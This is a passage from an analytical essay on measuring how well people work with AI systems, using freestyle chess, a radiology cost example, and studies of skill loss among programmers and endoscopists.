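*JobBench* (2026) tries to move AI from replacement to "enhancement" by choosing tasks that workers said they wanted to delegate. It has 130 tasks from 35 occupations, and the best of 36 models, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 45.9 in May 2026. But the agent still does the work alone, so the benchmark addresses which work AI takes over, not how well AI works with people.

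### Cost, noise and existing research

One objection to testing with people is that it is slow and expensive. Kulveit and colleagues reply that laboratories could share platforms, recruit participants in bulk as clinical trials do, and use simulated people in early rounds. Simulation only partly answers the objection, because simulated customers can be much easier to deal with than real ones. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge this, warning that simulated people probably show too little fatigue, bias and emotion.

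Real participants sometimes cost little. CentaurEval paid its participants, who were students and recent graduates, $1,800 in total. Experienced professionals would cost far more, and developers would have to repeat the test for every new model.

Differences between people also make the results noisy. Having the same people work in each condition helps, and Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how good participants are at working with AI so that testers can account for differences in skill. But the differences between models also shrink when people use them. In ChatBench, GPT-4o's 25-point lead over Llama fell to between 5 and 9 points. The number of answers needed to detect a difference rises with the square of how much it shrinks, so ranking these two models by their users' results would take roughly 8 to 25 times as many answers as testing the models alone, even if each answer were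 no noisier.

Human–computer interaction research already has tested ways of measuring trust and mental effort, and others may object that this is ordinary work in that field. Kulveit and colleagues answer that those methods rely on surveys, trained observers or people thinking aloud, which would not work for a leaderboard with hundreds of remote entries. Testers would need measures that a program can calculate from a session record, and would have to check that these reflect trust and mental effort. Until this is done, a small study using the existing methods is probably more trustworthy than a large leaderboard using unchecked measures.

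### Chess and the passing-stage objection

Kulveit and colleagues do not address the objection that human–AI pairs are only a passing stage. People who raise it usually point to chess, and argue that if researchers spend years learning to test pairs, they will finish just as the person becomes a hindrance.

Between 2005 and 2008, organisers held eight "freestyle" chess tournaments, open to people, programs and pairs of the two. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024) reports that pairs consistently took first place, although programs were already better than any human. The winning players credited their success partly to knowing their programs' strengths and weaknesses. *Effective Generative AI* (Saghafian and Idan, 2024) recounts the conclusion of Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, that a weak player with a machine and a good process could beat both a strong computer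 alone and a strong player with a machine and a worse process.

The tournaments suggest that a person can add something to an AI that is much better than they are. But the tournaments were seriously flawed as experiments, because teams chose their own programs and computers and the organisers didn't test how each set-up would have done without the people. Some of the pairs' success may have come from better equipment.

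A common estimate is that engines alone overtook the pairs around 2014, about a decade after the first freestyle events, but there is no agreed date. A pair can always match its engine by playing every move the engine suggests. To do better, the person has to overrule the engine and be right more often than wrong, which gets harder as the engine makes fewer mistakes and the remaining ones are harder for a person to spot.

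This happened in Shoresh and Loewenstein's simulation. They paired Maia, a program trained to play like a good amateur, with Leela, which had learned only by playing against itself. When the two disagreed, a "manager" chose which move to play. The pair played against another chess engine, scoring 1 for a win and 0.5 for a draw.

| Who chose the move | Average score |
|---|---|
| Maia alone | 0.40 |
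| Leela alone | 0.35 |
| Pair, with a strong chess engine as manager | 0.48 to 0.50 |
| Pair, with a manager trained to know which partner does better in which position | 0.54 |
| Pair, with a manager that could simulate both partners and the opponent | 0.80 |

These two partners were about equally strong. When Shoresh and Loewenstein used stronger versions of Leela, the two realistic managers' advantage shrank and then disappeared. The manager that could simulate everything still gained considerably, so the weaker partner's moves were sometimes better, but the realistic managers couldn't identify when. No people took part, and both partners played without looking ahead, so the results can't show when a real pair would stop being useful.

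*What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026) reviewed 84 groups of chess studies published since 2023 and found human–AI collaboration among the less explored topics.

Software may be going through the same stage. *Nothing to Check*, a blog post on the centaur era, quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that software engineering is already in its "centaur phase", which "may be very brief". Pairs might last longer in other jobs than in chess, where the rules are fixed and winning is exactly defined. A programmer's client often hasn't decided what they want, and a doctor may learn something from the patient that nobody typed into the system. These are reasons to expect a longer stage, but not a permanent one. Regular measurements of A and T would show an employer when it had ended, so the objection is a better reason to repeat pair tests than to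 skip them.

### When the pair beats the person but not the AI

In the X-ray example, the radiologist scores 70, the pair 80 and the AI alone 85. If the hospital goes only by these scores, it should let the AI read the images by itself, but several other considerations could change that decision.

Some errors matter far more than others. Suppose the department reads 1,000 X-rays a month. Most wrong readings cost $100 to correct, but a few serious ones cost $10,000. The radiologist makes more errors than she prevents but catches most of the serious ones. She spends two minutes on each image and earns $150 an hour.

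| | AI alone | Pair |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong readings | 150 | 200 |
| Serious ones among them | 6 | 2 |
| Cost of ordinary errors | $14,400 | $19,800 |
| Cost of serious errors | $60,000 | $20,000 |
| Radiologist's time | $0 | $5,000 |
| Total | $74,400 | $44,800 |

The pair is cheaper by $29,600 a month despite its lower score. If a serious error cost only $1,000, the AI alone would be cheaper by $6,400. The original test could not show which arrangement was cheaper, because an AI that makes 6 serious errors per 1,000 images has a 55% chance of making none in a test of 100. Reliably distinguishing 6 errors per 1,000 from 2 per 1,000 takes roughly 4,000 images for each arrangement, so it would be quicker to build a separate test from cases known to be dangerous.

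The test may also have left out some kinds of patient. Suppose it included no children, and the AI scores only 50 on children's wrists while the pair scores 70. If a fifth of the department's patients are children, the AI and the pair have the same overall score, because 0.8 × 85 + 0.2 × 50 and 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 70 both equal 78. If the proportion of children is higher, the pair does better. The hospital could also give adults' cases to the AI and children's cases to the radiologist, provided it can identify in advance the cases that the AI handles badly.

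The value of accountability is harder to measure. Patients and courts may want a named person to answer for a reading, and sometimes the law requires one. But a radiologist who signs 300 reports a day without time to look at them takes the blame for errors she had no chance to prevent. If the hospital keeps her for accountability, it should test her as an overseer, with planted errors and her normal workload. It could then use Khosravi and Huo's decision rule with a negative margin against the AI alone, set at the number of points of accuracy it will give up to have a named person responsible.

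Automating the radiologist's readings would also not automate the whole job. Brynjolfsson points out that reading mammograms is one of a radiologist's 27 tasks, which also include comforting worried patients and planning care with other doctors. In research published in 2018, he and his colleagues examined 950 occupations and found many in which machine learning could do some of the tasks, but none in which it could do all of them. AI has improved enormously since then, but a score on one task is still little evidence of how well AI can do the rest of a job.

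### People's skills change too

These calculations treat the radiologist's 70 as fixed. Once she starts using the AI every day, her own ability may change.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested whether programmers learn less when an AI helps them. The 52 participants were mostly junior engineers who used Python regularly but didn't know Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Half of them, chosen at random, had a chat assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone completed two short tasks with Trio and then took a quiz about it without AI.

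The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.01), but with so few people the true gap could be anywhere from about 4 to 30 points. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could be due to chance. The widest gap was on questions about finding faults in code, a skill people need to oversee an AI's work.

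Quiz scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Those who handed over most of the work scored below 40% on average, while those who asked for explanations or asked conceptual questions scored 65% or more. Shen and Tamkin didn't assign these habits at random, so the people who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn. The quiz also came immediately after a short session with one library, so the study can't show whether the gap would last or affect anyone's work a year later.

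Experienced people may lose skills they already have. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI for spotting growths in the bowel. After the introduction, the date of the examination determined whether the doctor used the AI, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

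| Examinations | Number | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, without the AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, with the AI | 734 | 25.3% |

Adenomas are growths that can develop into cancer. After doctors began using AI to help find them, the detection rate in colonoscopies done without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to the AI become less attentive without it.

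In the last row, doctors using the AI still found adenomas less often than before it arrived, so something else may have changed too. The centres carried out 1,382 examinations in the later period, 74% more than in the earlier one, and busier doctors may miss more. The patients may also have differed. The study had no comparison centres without AI, so it can't separate these explanations from a loss of skill.

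### Measuring people again without the AI

An AI can look more useful when the person using it loses skill. If a radiologist's unaided score falls from 70 to 65 while their score with the AI stays at 80, the uplift rises from 10 to 15 points. A hospital that checked only the uplift each year would conclude that its investment in the AI was paying off more.

To detect this, testers have to measure people without the AI before they start using it and again afterwards. Kulveit and colleagues include a short version in their plan for a first benchmark of pairs, in which programmers attempt a separate set of problems unaided before and after a session with AI. Skill loss at work would take months to measure and would need a comparison group, because people also improve with experience. In this invented example, both groups take the tests without AI:

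| | At the start | After six months | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists who use the AI at work | 70 | 66 | −4 |
| Radiologists who don't | 70 | 72 | +2 |

The estimated effect of using the AI is −6 points, because the first group lost 4 points and missed the 2-point gain that the second group made. Each test needs new images of the same difficulty. Another test after a month of unaided work would show whether the lost skill comes back.

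Finding a comparison group may be difficult, since many of METR's programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. A hospital group could introduce the system at different sites on randomly chosen dates and use the sites still waiting as the comparison, so nobody would have to give up a tool they already had.

Skill loss may do little harm if the AI is almost always available. If it is out of service 2% of the time, a department that scores 80 with it and 66 without it still averages 79.7. The greater danger is that the radiologist stops noticing the AI's mistakes, which the pair's score can hide. In the original example, she was right and the AI wrong on 10 of the 100 images, and she kept her own answer on 5 of them. If she lost confidence and accepted every AI answer, she would miss those 5 errors, but she would also stop overruling the AI when it was right. The pair's score would rise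 from 80 to 85. The hospital would see its best result so far even though she no longer caught any errors, and it would not discover the problem unless it also tested her alone.
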